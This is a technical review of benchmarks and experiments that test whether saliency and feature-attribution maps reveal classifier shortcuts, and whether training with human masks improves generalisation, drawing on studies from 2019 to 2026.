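A planted cue is not a useful test if the model can ignore it. In one early benchmark, dogs and birds appeared on different backgrounds, and the correct map was supposed to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a model on those data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) and found that it was highly accurate when given either the background alone or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

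Their own procedure starts by weakening the link between the original images and their labels. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the original content cannot help predict them. Next, they alter the images according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model that scores well above max(r, 1 − r) must be using the watermark.

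The correct area for the map has to include places where a cue could have been but is not. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, so a map that highlights the top edge may be correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every pixel that any of the alterations could change, and measure how much of the map falls there:

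share = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels that the alterations can change ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels,

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. For a nearly perfect model trained with r = 0.5, they expect a share close to 100%.

The researchers collected photographs of birds and trained 100 networks, each on two similar species and one of five planted cues: a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random pixels or a watermark. Test accuracy exceeded 95% in 70% of cases. SHAP gave the best maps of these networks, placing an average of 69% of its scores in the correct area. That area covered 40% of the image on average, so randomly scattered scores would have reached 40%. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

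Even SHAP worked consistently only for watermarks. The share of attribution it assigned to the watermark rose as the network became more accurate during training, but with other methods and cues the trend was weak or noisy. Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible each cue was while keeping its area fixed. The watermark's letters ranged from 7 to 15 pixels in size, and the standard deviation of the blur from 2 to 10 pixels. SHAP's share rose with the size of the letters, and no other method showed a consistent trend. A developer can often spot a large watermark without help and needs the map most for a faint one, where SHAP's share was lower.

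When r is above 0.5, a model can use both the cue and the original content. Applying the Shapley rule to a perfect model's accuracy should give the cue at least 1.5 − r of the total credit, or 80% at r = 0.7. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but the share it gave the cue fell as expected with increasing r only when the cue was a watermark.

Requiring a share of 100% may be too strict for some of these cues. To judge whether the centre of a photograph is unusually dark, a model can compare it with the surrounding pixels. Those pixels contain no information about the label, but they can act as suppressors, like x₂ in Example A, so a map that highlights them may be faithful. This objection is weak for a watermark, because its letters are recognisable on their own.

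The procedure also works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with over 97% accuracy had to be using the articles. People often treat a network's attention weights as attributions, but only 8.6% of the attention fell on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Over eleven training runs, the articles' share of attention averaged 10.3%.

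Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen attribution method before anyone relies on its maps. The developer trains a model that has to use a known cue, then checks whether the method highlights it.

### Relative importance and hand-built networks

It is easier to know which of two models relies more on a feature than how much either relies on it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used every combination, making 100,000 images in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, but raised the scene network's from 94.0% to 95.5%.

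The map should therefore give the object more weight in the object network than in the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. In the scene network, the pasted object should also get less weight than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this condition most often.

Yang and Kim then used optimisation to construct a dog-like pattern that left a network's output almost unchanged. In over 80% of images, most methods gave that part of the image much more weight once the pattern was added. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were again the exceptions. But a method can do well on this test by reacting weakly to everything, and plain gradients differed little between the object and scene networks.

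They also trained ten scene networks in which a dog appeared in every image of one scene class (bamboo forest), of two classes, and so on up to all ten. The more classes contained the dog, the less it helped identify the scene. Removing the dog from the bamboo forest images lowered accuracy on them by 19 percentage points in the first network and about two in the last. Grad-CAM's score for the dog closely followed the size of this accuracy drop across the networks, while guided backpropagation outlined the dog in every one.

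High accuracy can show that a network uses a cue, but not which part of the cue it uses. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a map that gave the centre no importance would have been correct. They therefore built another network and set its weights by hand. This network counts the pixels of certain colours and names the most common colour, so every pixel of those colours matters equally and the background doesn't matter.

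Integrated gradients failed the test on this network with the usual black reference input, but passed when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey. LIME passed or failed depending on which software divided the image into superpixels. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. Since a hand-built network differs from a trained one, passing this test is weak evidence that a method works on other networks. The failures are more informative, because they occurred in a very simple case, and with real photographs nobody can look up the right reference input.

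### When nobody knows the cue

The researchers in all these tests knew where to look, which a developer inspecting a new model usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray (bone age), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class, which in the bone-age task was the pre-puberty class.

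To confirm that a model relies on the cue, they take images without it that the model assigns to some other class, add the cue, and count how often the prediction switches to the cue's class:

spurious score = P(model predicts the cue's class once the cue is added | it predicted another class before).

They call a model spurious if the score is above 0.85, and normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class. Spurious and normal models are called faulty and clean below.

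Adebayo and colleagues then compare pairs of maps using SSIM, the similarity index from the randomisation tests. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows values for the bone-age task. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

| Maps compared | Desired value | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
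|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal map | High | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| False alarm: clean model on tagged images, and the ideal map | Low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm: clean and faulty models on tagged images | Low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Unknown cue: clean and faulty models on untagged images | Low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

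The faulty model's maps match the tag moderately well, but so do the maps of a model that does not use the tag. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better in the clean model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted in that gradient map would have learned almost nothing about whether the model relied on it. Part of the agreement may come from empty areas, because a patch that is blank in both maps gets a perfect SSIM score. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

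The blurred background was harder to detect. In the bone-age task, the four methods scored 0.13 to 0.21 on the known-cue measure. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses a colour cast as one of its planted shortcuts. Like the sepia tone in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, the colour cast has no location.

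A developer who already suspects the tag does not need a map, because they can test that suspicion directly with the spurious score. Maps are potentially most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects, so the unknown-cue measure matters most.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. They reason that if a faulty model's maps look just like a clean model's, nothing will alert the developer. But only guided backpropagation, which scored 0.75, fits that description. The three gradient methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. With these methods, the maps of faulty models differed from those of clean models, even on images without the tag.

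A developer probably could not notice the difference. She has one model and no clean version to compare it with, and a map of a hand does not look wrong just because another model would have produced a different one. Two clean models that started from different random weights may also give different maps. The unknown-cue measure does not compare two clean models, so a score of 0.37 could reflect the shortcut or just the usual variation between training runs.

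The measure also assumes that the developer looks only at images without the tag. In the bone-age task, the tag was on the training images of a whole class, so anyone who browsed them would soon find it. But checking tagged images makes false alarms a problem, because for the three gradient methods, the maps of clean and faulty models were more alike on tagged images, where they should differ most, than on untagged ones.

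### Two hundred people judge a faulty model

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some learned in advance that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, or one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions.

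Another kind of explanation was TCAV, which tests whether a model uses a concept the user has chosen. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as pictures with a tag. TCAV finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these examples from other images, then measures how the class score changes along that direction. The remaining kind, influence functions, shows the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

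| Explanation | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV has an advantage here because it scores a named concept, whereas a SmoothGrad user has to interpret a picture. But TCAV tests only the concepts its user specifies. In a separate experiment, its scores for ordinary anatomical concepts gave no sign that the model relied on a tag.

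The saliency maps may have had some effect. People with SmoothGrad rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, with or without the warning, and unwarned people rated the faulty model lower with any of the explanations than with predictions alone. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, since people who had the warning but no explanation rated the faulty model one point above the clean one. A median of 3 also means the typical participant was undecided about a model that should not have been used.

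### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models from different random weights. They trained the classifier to distinguish faulty from clean models using integrated gradients maps from 70 models in each group, then tested it on maps from the remaining 30 in each group. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and 50% would mean that it had found no useful information in the maps.

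The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. On dSprites, a collection of simple flat shapes, the classifier judged from a single map whether the model was faulty, and its accuracy was 72% for noise, 80% for the square and 83% for the stripe. On 3dshapes, which contains rendered scenes of coloured objects, its accuracy was 99% to 100%. The test models had random starting weights that were new to the classifier, so ordinary variation between training runs cannot explain these results. The unknown-cue measure lacked this comparison.

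Faulty models could be identified from their maps even when the image did not contain the cue. For such images in dSprites, accuracy was 84% to 90% if the image belonged to the cue's class and 59% to 69% if it belonged to another. On 3dshapes, accuracy was almost perfect even for images from unrelated classes, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the cue in those maps.

So a heat map can contain evidence of a shortcut that people do not see. But the classifier had been trained on labelled maps from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut as the test models, and a developer who does not suspect a shortcut has no such maps. The classifier was also nearly perfectly accurate on unrelated 3dshapes images, which suggests that it detected some general difference between the two groups of models. That difference need not indicate what the shortcut is or where it appears.

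Cardozo and colleagues also tested the SSIM measures on artificial heat maps. An ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-cue measure, but a map of pure noise scored 0.965. The classifier separated the two clearly, with 82% accuracy for ideal maps and 51% for noise. A fixed scale for weak, moderate and high similarity therefore does not transfer from one set of maps to another.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

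False alarms also appeared in a larger experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. *Feature salience* compares three groups of networks. The first trained on images with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second on images with a watermark on half of each class, and the third on images without watermarks. The first group learned the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 on test images that had the same link between watermark and class, and 0.79 on images that didn't.

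The researchers then measured the ratio of the average score inside the watermarked area to the average over the whole image. With all five attribution methods, and for all three groups, this ratio was about 2 when the test image had a watermark and about 1 when it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks trained without watermarks, and an edge detector, which uses no network, gave similar results.

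Some of these high scores may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean images but 0.85 on test images where most of the dogs had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output. The maps did not show whether it was a shortcut. A second experiment is harder to reconcile with faithfulness. The researchers reversed the encoding of brightness, so that 1 stood for the darkest value instead of the lightest, and trained new networks, which were about as accurate as the earlier ones. With two of the five methods, adding a watermark now clearly lowered the relative score of the watermarked area instead of raising it. These results cover only one type of network and the methods' default settings.

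One approach is to train the clean model that a developer normally lacks. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train a second model on data in which a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex, is balanced across the classes, and a third to predict the attribute. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their typical attribution in each model, and check whether the suspect model's ranking is shifted towards the attribute predictor's. On photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, their measures varied with how strongly the attribute was linked to the label in training. People don't need to be able to see the cue to use this method, but they do need to suspect the attribute and have labels for it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026),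 which sorts maps into recurring spatial patterns, also starts from known attributes.

Another response is to combine maps from many images, so that the developer does not have to pick the right image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises the scores in a table of meaningful image regions, and it detected planted shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces errors back to pixels in the training images. It planted a patch in pictures of one class, and as the patch became more common in training, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it.

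*Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier designed to produce a summary picture for each disease. When the researchers added the text tag "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the tag was legible in the summary for that condition, and nobody had to choose a tagged image to see it. The tag was also faintly visible in the summary for oedema, a build-up of fluid that often accompanies an enlarged heart, although the researchers had not linked the tag to oedema.

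## Correcting the map and measuring generalisation

If a misplaced highlight on a saliency map shows why a model fails on new data, training the model to move the highlight to the right place should usually reduce those failures. Tests with planted cues cannot check this because they don't change the model. Viviano and colleagues trained classifiers with several methods that use human-drawn masks, then measured both the maps and the predictions on data where the shortcut no longer worked. They initially expected the maps and predictions to improve together.

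### Five ways to use a mask

All their classifiers use ResNet-18, a standard image network. Two of the five methods, GradMask and the penalty of Ross and colleagues, are attribution priors. A simpler method is to train on masked images, which keep the pixels inside the mask unchanged and randomly shuffle those outside it. Shuffling destroys any shapes in the background but keeps its overall brightness. The order changes each time, so the network cannot learn a fixed pattern. The network is tested on complete images.

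ActDiff, short for activation difference, runs both the complete and the masked version of each training image through the network. Its loss is

L = L_c + λ × ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂,

where L_c is the classification loss and o(x) is the list of numbers that a layer near the end of the network computes for image x. The penalty is zero if shuffling the background makes no difference to those numbers. ActDiff never computes an attribution, so it is not an attribution prior in the strict sense, but it has the same aim. The remaining method trains a second network to tell from o(x) whether the image was masked, while the classifier learns to make that impossible. The table below calls it adversarial training.

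For each method, Viviano and colleagues used an automated search to choose the learning rate and penalty weight by the AUC on validation data in which the shortcut was already reversed. They then trained every classifier ten times from different random seeds. The results below are averages over those runs.

### Where map and performance improve together, and where they don't

In the synthetic task, the network has to tell whether a picture contains one cross or two. The crosses can be anywhere, but each of the 500 training images also has a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. In the validation and test images, the corners are swapped. The ordinary classifier learned to rely on the box and got nearly every test image wrong, with an AUC of about 0. Masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training all learned to count crosses. The two attribution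 priors stopped the network from relying on the box, but they were unstable in training and never did as well.

Across these runs, classifiers with a higher IoU also had a higher AUC, as expected under the usual view of saliency maps. Masked training was a partial exception, because its maps still highlighted the box even though its predictions were right.

The other two tasks use real X-rays. The heart task has 5,542 training images, and the pneumonia task has 2,696, with boxes that mark the pneumonia. The table shows the results when the training data linked the disease to the imaging centre in the heart task, or to the direction of the X-ray in the pneumonia task, and the test data reversed the link. The last row shows an ordinary classifier trained and tested on data without a link.

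| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU, integrated gradients | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU, integrated gradients | Pneumonia: IoU, input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
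| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, no link in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

On the heart data, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the map and the AUC, but by very different amounts. ActDiff raised the IoU from 0.33 to 0.58, but its AUC rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, a gain of 1.6 times the standard error of the difference. The classifier trained without a link (last row) had a lower IoU than ActDiff, 0.42, but a much higher AUC, 0.93, so anyone choosing between the two by their maps would pick the worse classifier. Masked training had the highest AUC of the five methods, although its average map put even more weight on the shoulders than the ordinary classifier's did.

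On the pneumonia data, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. This means the share of the highest-scoring pixels inside a doctor's box fell from about 10% to about 4%. The paper's text describes a small increase in IoU, but its table shows a decrease with all three attribution methods. GradMask had the best input-gradient IoU, 0.17, the same as the classifier trained without a link, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

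The results for Ross and colleagues' penalty provide little evidence about attribution priors. In both shifted tasks, the search returned a weight of 0.0001, the smallest available, so the penalty was almost switched off.

When the data contained no shift, none of the methods helped much and some lowered the AUC. For pneumonia, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.60 with ActDiff and to 0.50 with masked training. For the heart, ActDiff lowered it from 0.93 to 0.63. A second search that allowed much smaller weights brought the heart AUC back to 0.93, but the pneumonia AUC reached only 0.61. These methods are therefore risky for a developer who does not know whether a shift is coming.

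### The right region and the wrong evidence

A toy example shows how a model can have a perfect map and still fail. Take an X-ray of 100 pixels, 40 of them lung, and a mask that covers exactly those 40. Every pixel of a healthy patient has a brightness of 0.5 on scanner A, and pneumonia adds 0.05 to each lung pixel. Scanner B brightens every pixel by 0.1. The model's output is the mean brightness of the lung:

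f(x) = (1/40) × Σ xᵢ over the lung pixels.

The gradient is 1/40 at each lung pixel and 0 elsewhere, so the map lies entirely inside the mask and its IoU is 1. The map is also faithful, because nothing outside the lung affects the output. GradMask's penalty is zero, and ActDiff's is too, because shuffling the 60 pixels outside the lung changes nothing the model uses.

Healthy patients score 0.50 on scanner A and 0.60 on scanner B, and sick patients score 0.55 and 0.65. Suppose that 90% of the sick patients in the training data come from scanner B and 90% of the healthy ones from scanner A. The model ranks a sick patient below a healthy one only if the sick one comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 10% × 10% = 1% of pairs, so the AUC is 0.99. If the test data reverse these proportions, the model ranks 90% × 90% = 81% of pairs wrongly. The AUC falls to 0.19, almost the same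 as the ordinary pneumonia classifier's 0.20, because the model's scores depend on the scanner, which it detects from the correct part of the image.

A better model would subtract the average of ten background pixels from the lung average. The scanner's 0.1 then cancels, every sick patient scores 0.05 higher than every healthy one, and the AUC is 1 on both sets of data. But the size of the gradient is 1/10 at those background pixels and 1/40 in the lung, so the 40 highest-scoring pixels include all ten background pixels and 30 lung pixels. This gives an IoU of 30/50, or 0.6. The background pixels are suppressors, like x₂ in Example A, and GradMask would penalise the model for using them. A penalty strong enough to make this map perfect could lead training back to the first model, with its AUC of 0.19.

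The opposite case, good predictions with a bad map, can also arise because a convolutional network slides each filter over the whole image. A filter learned from tissue inside the mask therefore also responds to similar texture outside it. Viviano and colleagues suggest that this is probably why their trained models still gave weight to pixels outside the mask. It would also explain the synthetic maps from masked training. That network never saw an intact box, but some of its filters for crosses probably respond to the edges of one.

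### How far the experiment can be generalised

The pneumonia task resembles the toy example because the direction of the X-ray changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and torso. The shortcut was therefore available inside the mask, where none of the penalties could remove it. The heart mask was also crude, a circle that excluded little more than the edges of the picture. In the synthetic task, where the shortcut lay entirely outside the mask, correcting the map coincided with better predictions. The results from the three tasks suggest that a corrected map helps when the shortcut is confined to an area the mask excludes. They do not show that maps and generalisation are never related, and Viviano and colleagues caution against that conclusion, citing their small samples and large shifts.

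Two appendices of the paper make the gain from ActDiff harder to interpret. In the wider search, the chosen weight for the shifted pneumonia data was about one trillionth, and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than with the original weight of 1.6. Viviano and colleagues suspect that small masks make even a tiny penalty powerful. A weight of one trillionth should hardly affect training, though, so something other than the masks probably caused much of the improvement in AUC. The learning rate might be the cause, since it was nearly 600 times lower than the ordinary classifier's, but the search could have picked a low rate for that classifier too and did not. Whatever the cause, a classifier with an AUC of 0.68 still had worse maps than one with an AUC of 0.20.

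The other appendix repeats the shifted experiments with validation data that share the training set's skew, which is the normal situation for a developer with data from one source. All penalty weights were 1, and each figure is an average over five runs. On the pneumonia test data, ActDiff scored 0.33 and the ordinary classifier 0.37, so ActDiff no longer had an advantage. The paper does not explain why the ordinary classifier did better than in the main experiment, where it scored 0.20 with the same settings. On the heart data, masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, against 0.64 for the ordinary classifier. Viviano and colleagues recommend using data from a different environment to choose the penalty weight.

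A similar comparison on ordinary photographs found a closer but still loose link between map and accuracy. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg tested classifiers on objects pasted onto backgrounds from another class. They measured how well each map separated the object from the background, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The ordinary classifier had a map score of 58.2 and an accuracy of 47.5%. Adding training images with shuffled backgrounds raised these to 61.6 and 53.3%. A strong gradient penalty gave almost the same map score, 61.2, but an accuracy of 45.9%, below the ordinary classifier's. Across all the models they trained, the map score accounted for about 40% of the variation in accuracy on the swapped backgrounds. It did not correlate positively with accuracy on unaltered photographs. A stronger link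 than in the X-ray tasks is to be expected here, because the misleading cue was the background, which the masks exclude.

### When random masks work just as well

An improvement after training with masks does not prove that the masks caused it. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this with visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In their main benchmark, answers occur at different frequencies in the training and test data. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sport in the training data, a model that ignores the picture does well on that data but badly on the test.

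Two existing methods, HINT and SCR, make the model's gradients favour image regions that people consider relevant. They raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% and 49.1% respectively. When Shrestha and colleagues gave both methods the irrelevant regions instead, accuracy was 48.0% and 49.2%. With random regions, it was 48.1% and 49.1%. A penalty that used no regions, and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached 48.9%.

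All of these versions lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 70% and 78%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work as regularisation, by reducing the model's reliance on how common each answer is. On a benchmark where answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Even with the human regions, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. Viviano and colleagues did not try random masks, and their result with a weight of one trillionth shows why this control would have been useful.

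### The VisFIS argument about faithfulness

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) included the random control and found that human masks can make a real difference. Its method, visual feature importance supervision, combines four training objectives. The model should answer correctly when given only the important regions (sufficiency) and answer with low confidence when given only the unimportant ones (uncertainty). Its attributions should be zero for unimportant regions (invariance) and resemble the human scores overall (alignment).

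Much of the analysis uses computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. On test questions with shifted answer frequencies, VisFIS scored 43.8%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training and 39.1% for the best method without human masks. With random masks it scored 33.3%, so the improvement depended on the human information.

Ying and colleagues then asked why it helped. Earlier work had assumed that accuracy improves because the maps become more plausible, but the average plausibility of a model's maps had a correlation of only 0.14 ± 0.19 with its accuracy. So they sorted 4 million individual predictions by how faithful each map was, using versions of the deletion and insertion tests to measure faithfulness.

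Among the most faithful maps, accuracy rose with plausibility, from about 12.5% when the map matched the human one as poorly as possible to about 90% when it matched closely. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy. The argument is that a plausible map is a good sign only if it also describes what the model did, because then the model used the evidence a person would use, and that evidence usually leads to the right answer.

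Viviano and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so this could explain part of what they found, but not all of it. In the toy example, the lung map is both plausible and faithful, yet the model is wrong about most pairs of patients. Faithfulness guarantees that the model used the marked region, but the VisFIS argument also assumes that nothing in that region is misleading. That assumption is reasonable for the generated scenes, where the main shortcut was in the wording of the questions, but it fails for an X-ray in which every pixel depends on the scanner.

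The pattern is also a correlation, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, and easy questions might produce both better maps and better answers. Their best model complicates the explanation, because the rank correlation between its maps and the human ones was 0.23, lower than the 0.29 of the ordinary model it beat by seven points. The alignment objective alone raised this correlation to 0.37 and accuracy on the shifted questions to 41.6%. The sufficiency objective alone lowered the correlation to 0.16 but achieved nearly the same accuracy, 40.9%.

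Ying and colleagues found that adding such measures to ordinary test accuracy did not improve predictions of which models would cope with a shift. They fitted statistical models to the results of 90 trained networks and predicted those of 10 others, with repeated random splits. Test accuracy alone, measured without a shift, had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy under the shift. Adding plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861, and adding three measures of whether the model was right for the right reasons gave 0.852.

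### Satisfying the penalty without changing the model

Training on attributions can itself make a map less faithful. Suppose one pixel, s, is 0 in every healthy training image and 1 in every sick one, and the model's output is

f(s) = 3s² − 2s³.

The output rises from 0 to 1 as s does, so the model depends entirely on the shortcut. But the slope is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1. Penalising the gradient at the training images therefore does not correct this dependence, and a gradient map of any of those images shows nothing at the pixel.

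Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a general version for a regression with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. They fix the gradient for the irrelevant feature at zero at every training point and show that the fitted function can still change with that feature. The change has a lower bound that shrinks only if one assumes very smooth functions from the start. In a neural network, the usual way to impose smoothness is to penalise large weights, which also makes the network less responsive to the features it should use. When they trained a small network on points in a plane, the boundary between the classes likewise ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between, until they added a strong penalty on the weights.

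Heo and colleagues propose varying the irrelevant pixels during training while requiring the model to predict correctly. This works less well when there are many such pixels. In a simplified case, D irrelevant features all equal the target, and the one relevant feature equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the best linear model gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 90, this weight is only 0.1, because the average of the 90 noisy irrelevant features still predicts the target very well. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining this approach with a gradient penalty.

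Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, change the penalty itself. They penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training image:

λ × max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂,

where m is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for relevant ones, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ξ is a change of size at most ε. In the one-pixel example, an ε of 0.5 is enough to reach s = 0.5, where the slope is 1.5, so the penalty can no longer miss the shortcut. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, and Ghitu and colleagues compare three approximations.

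In the photographs of skin lesions, the shortcut was the coloured patches beside benign lesions, which a mask can exclude. On the group of images where each model does worst, they report accuracy of 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, and 78.2% with the best version of the new penalty. Average accuracy was 82.0%, 72.5% and 87.3% respectively, so the older penalty improved accuracy on the worst group but reduced it on others. The best approximation varied between datasets, and the results for some of them differed a lot from run to run. Even so, this is good evidence that an attribution penalty can change what a model does.

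A penalty can also miss parts of the network. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained text classifiers to judge whether a review is positive, with a penalty that made the last layer's attention weights more closely match words people had marked as relevant. The chance that a marked word ranked above an unmarked one rose from 36% to 79%. When they ranked the words with DecompX, an attribution method that follows each word's contribution through all the layers, the chance only went from 57.5% to 57.8%. The layers below the last were apparently still combining the same words as before.

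The classifiers nevertheless did slightly better on reviews from other sources. Their F1 score, which combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on one set of film reviews. This small gain came without any clear increase in reliance on the marked words. Ferreira and colleagues then tried to make the networks depend on those words by requiring a close match for a measure that combines attention across all layers. Reliance increased greatly, with the DecompX match rising to 81%, but the F1 score fell on all four outside collections, including from 91.0 to 89.6 on the same film reviews and from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp reviews. All figures are averages over 15 runs.

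### Three kinds of shortcut and four outcomes

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tests the four VisFIS objectives separately against three kinds of shortcut. The images show small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, and the model has to identify which of ten garments is shown. The shortcut is a coloured square in the top-left corner, the category of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. In training, it matches the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with five runs for each objective and penalty weight.

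Invariance and alignment act on the attributions, which here are the input gradient. Sufficiency and uncertainty instead use the mask to make new training images. Sufficiency trains the model on the garment alone against a uniform background. Uncertainty trains it on the image with the garment covered, so that it learns not to give a confident answer in that case.

The main measure of behaviour was accuracy on test images where the shortcut was random. The attribution penalties raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, and training on foreground-only images raised it by up to 4.8. The gains were largest where the shortcut had been strongest in training. Foreground-only images worked well against the square and strongly linked backgrounds, because removing everything except the garment removes those shortcuts. They worked less well against the colour cast, which also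 tints the garment, just as the scanner in the toy example brightens the lung.

To see which evidence the models used, the researchers tested them on the garment without the shortcut and on the shortcut without the garment, then compared the two accuracies. Sufficiency shifted the models towards the garment most reliably, again mainly for the square and the background. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

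The order was reversed for plausibility. The researchers used six attribution methods and measured the share of the attribution that fell on the garment. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 points on average, while sufficiency raised it only modestly. The increase was clearest for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which are closely related to the trained signal. It was weaker for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which do not use gradients. Ferreira and colleagues found the same kind of gap between trained and untrained attributions in text.

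The fourth outcome was faithfulness. The test removes pixels step by step, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and computes

Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where n is the number of steps. Lᵢ is 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps of removing the lowest-scoring pixels and 0 otherwise, and Mᵢ is the same for the highest-scoring ones. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight. No objective improved this score consistently. With a 95% link between background and garment, sufficiency improved the ResNet's accuracy and its use of the garment, yet the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods.

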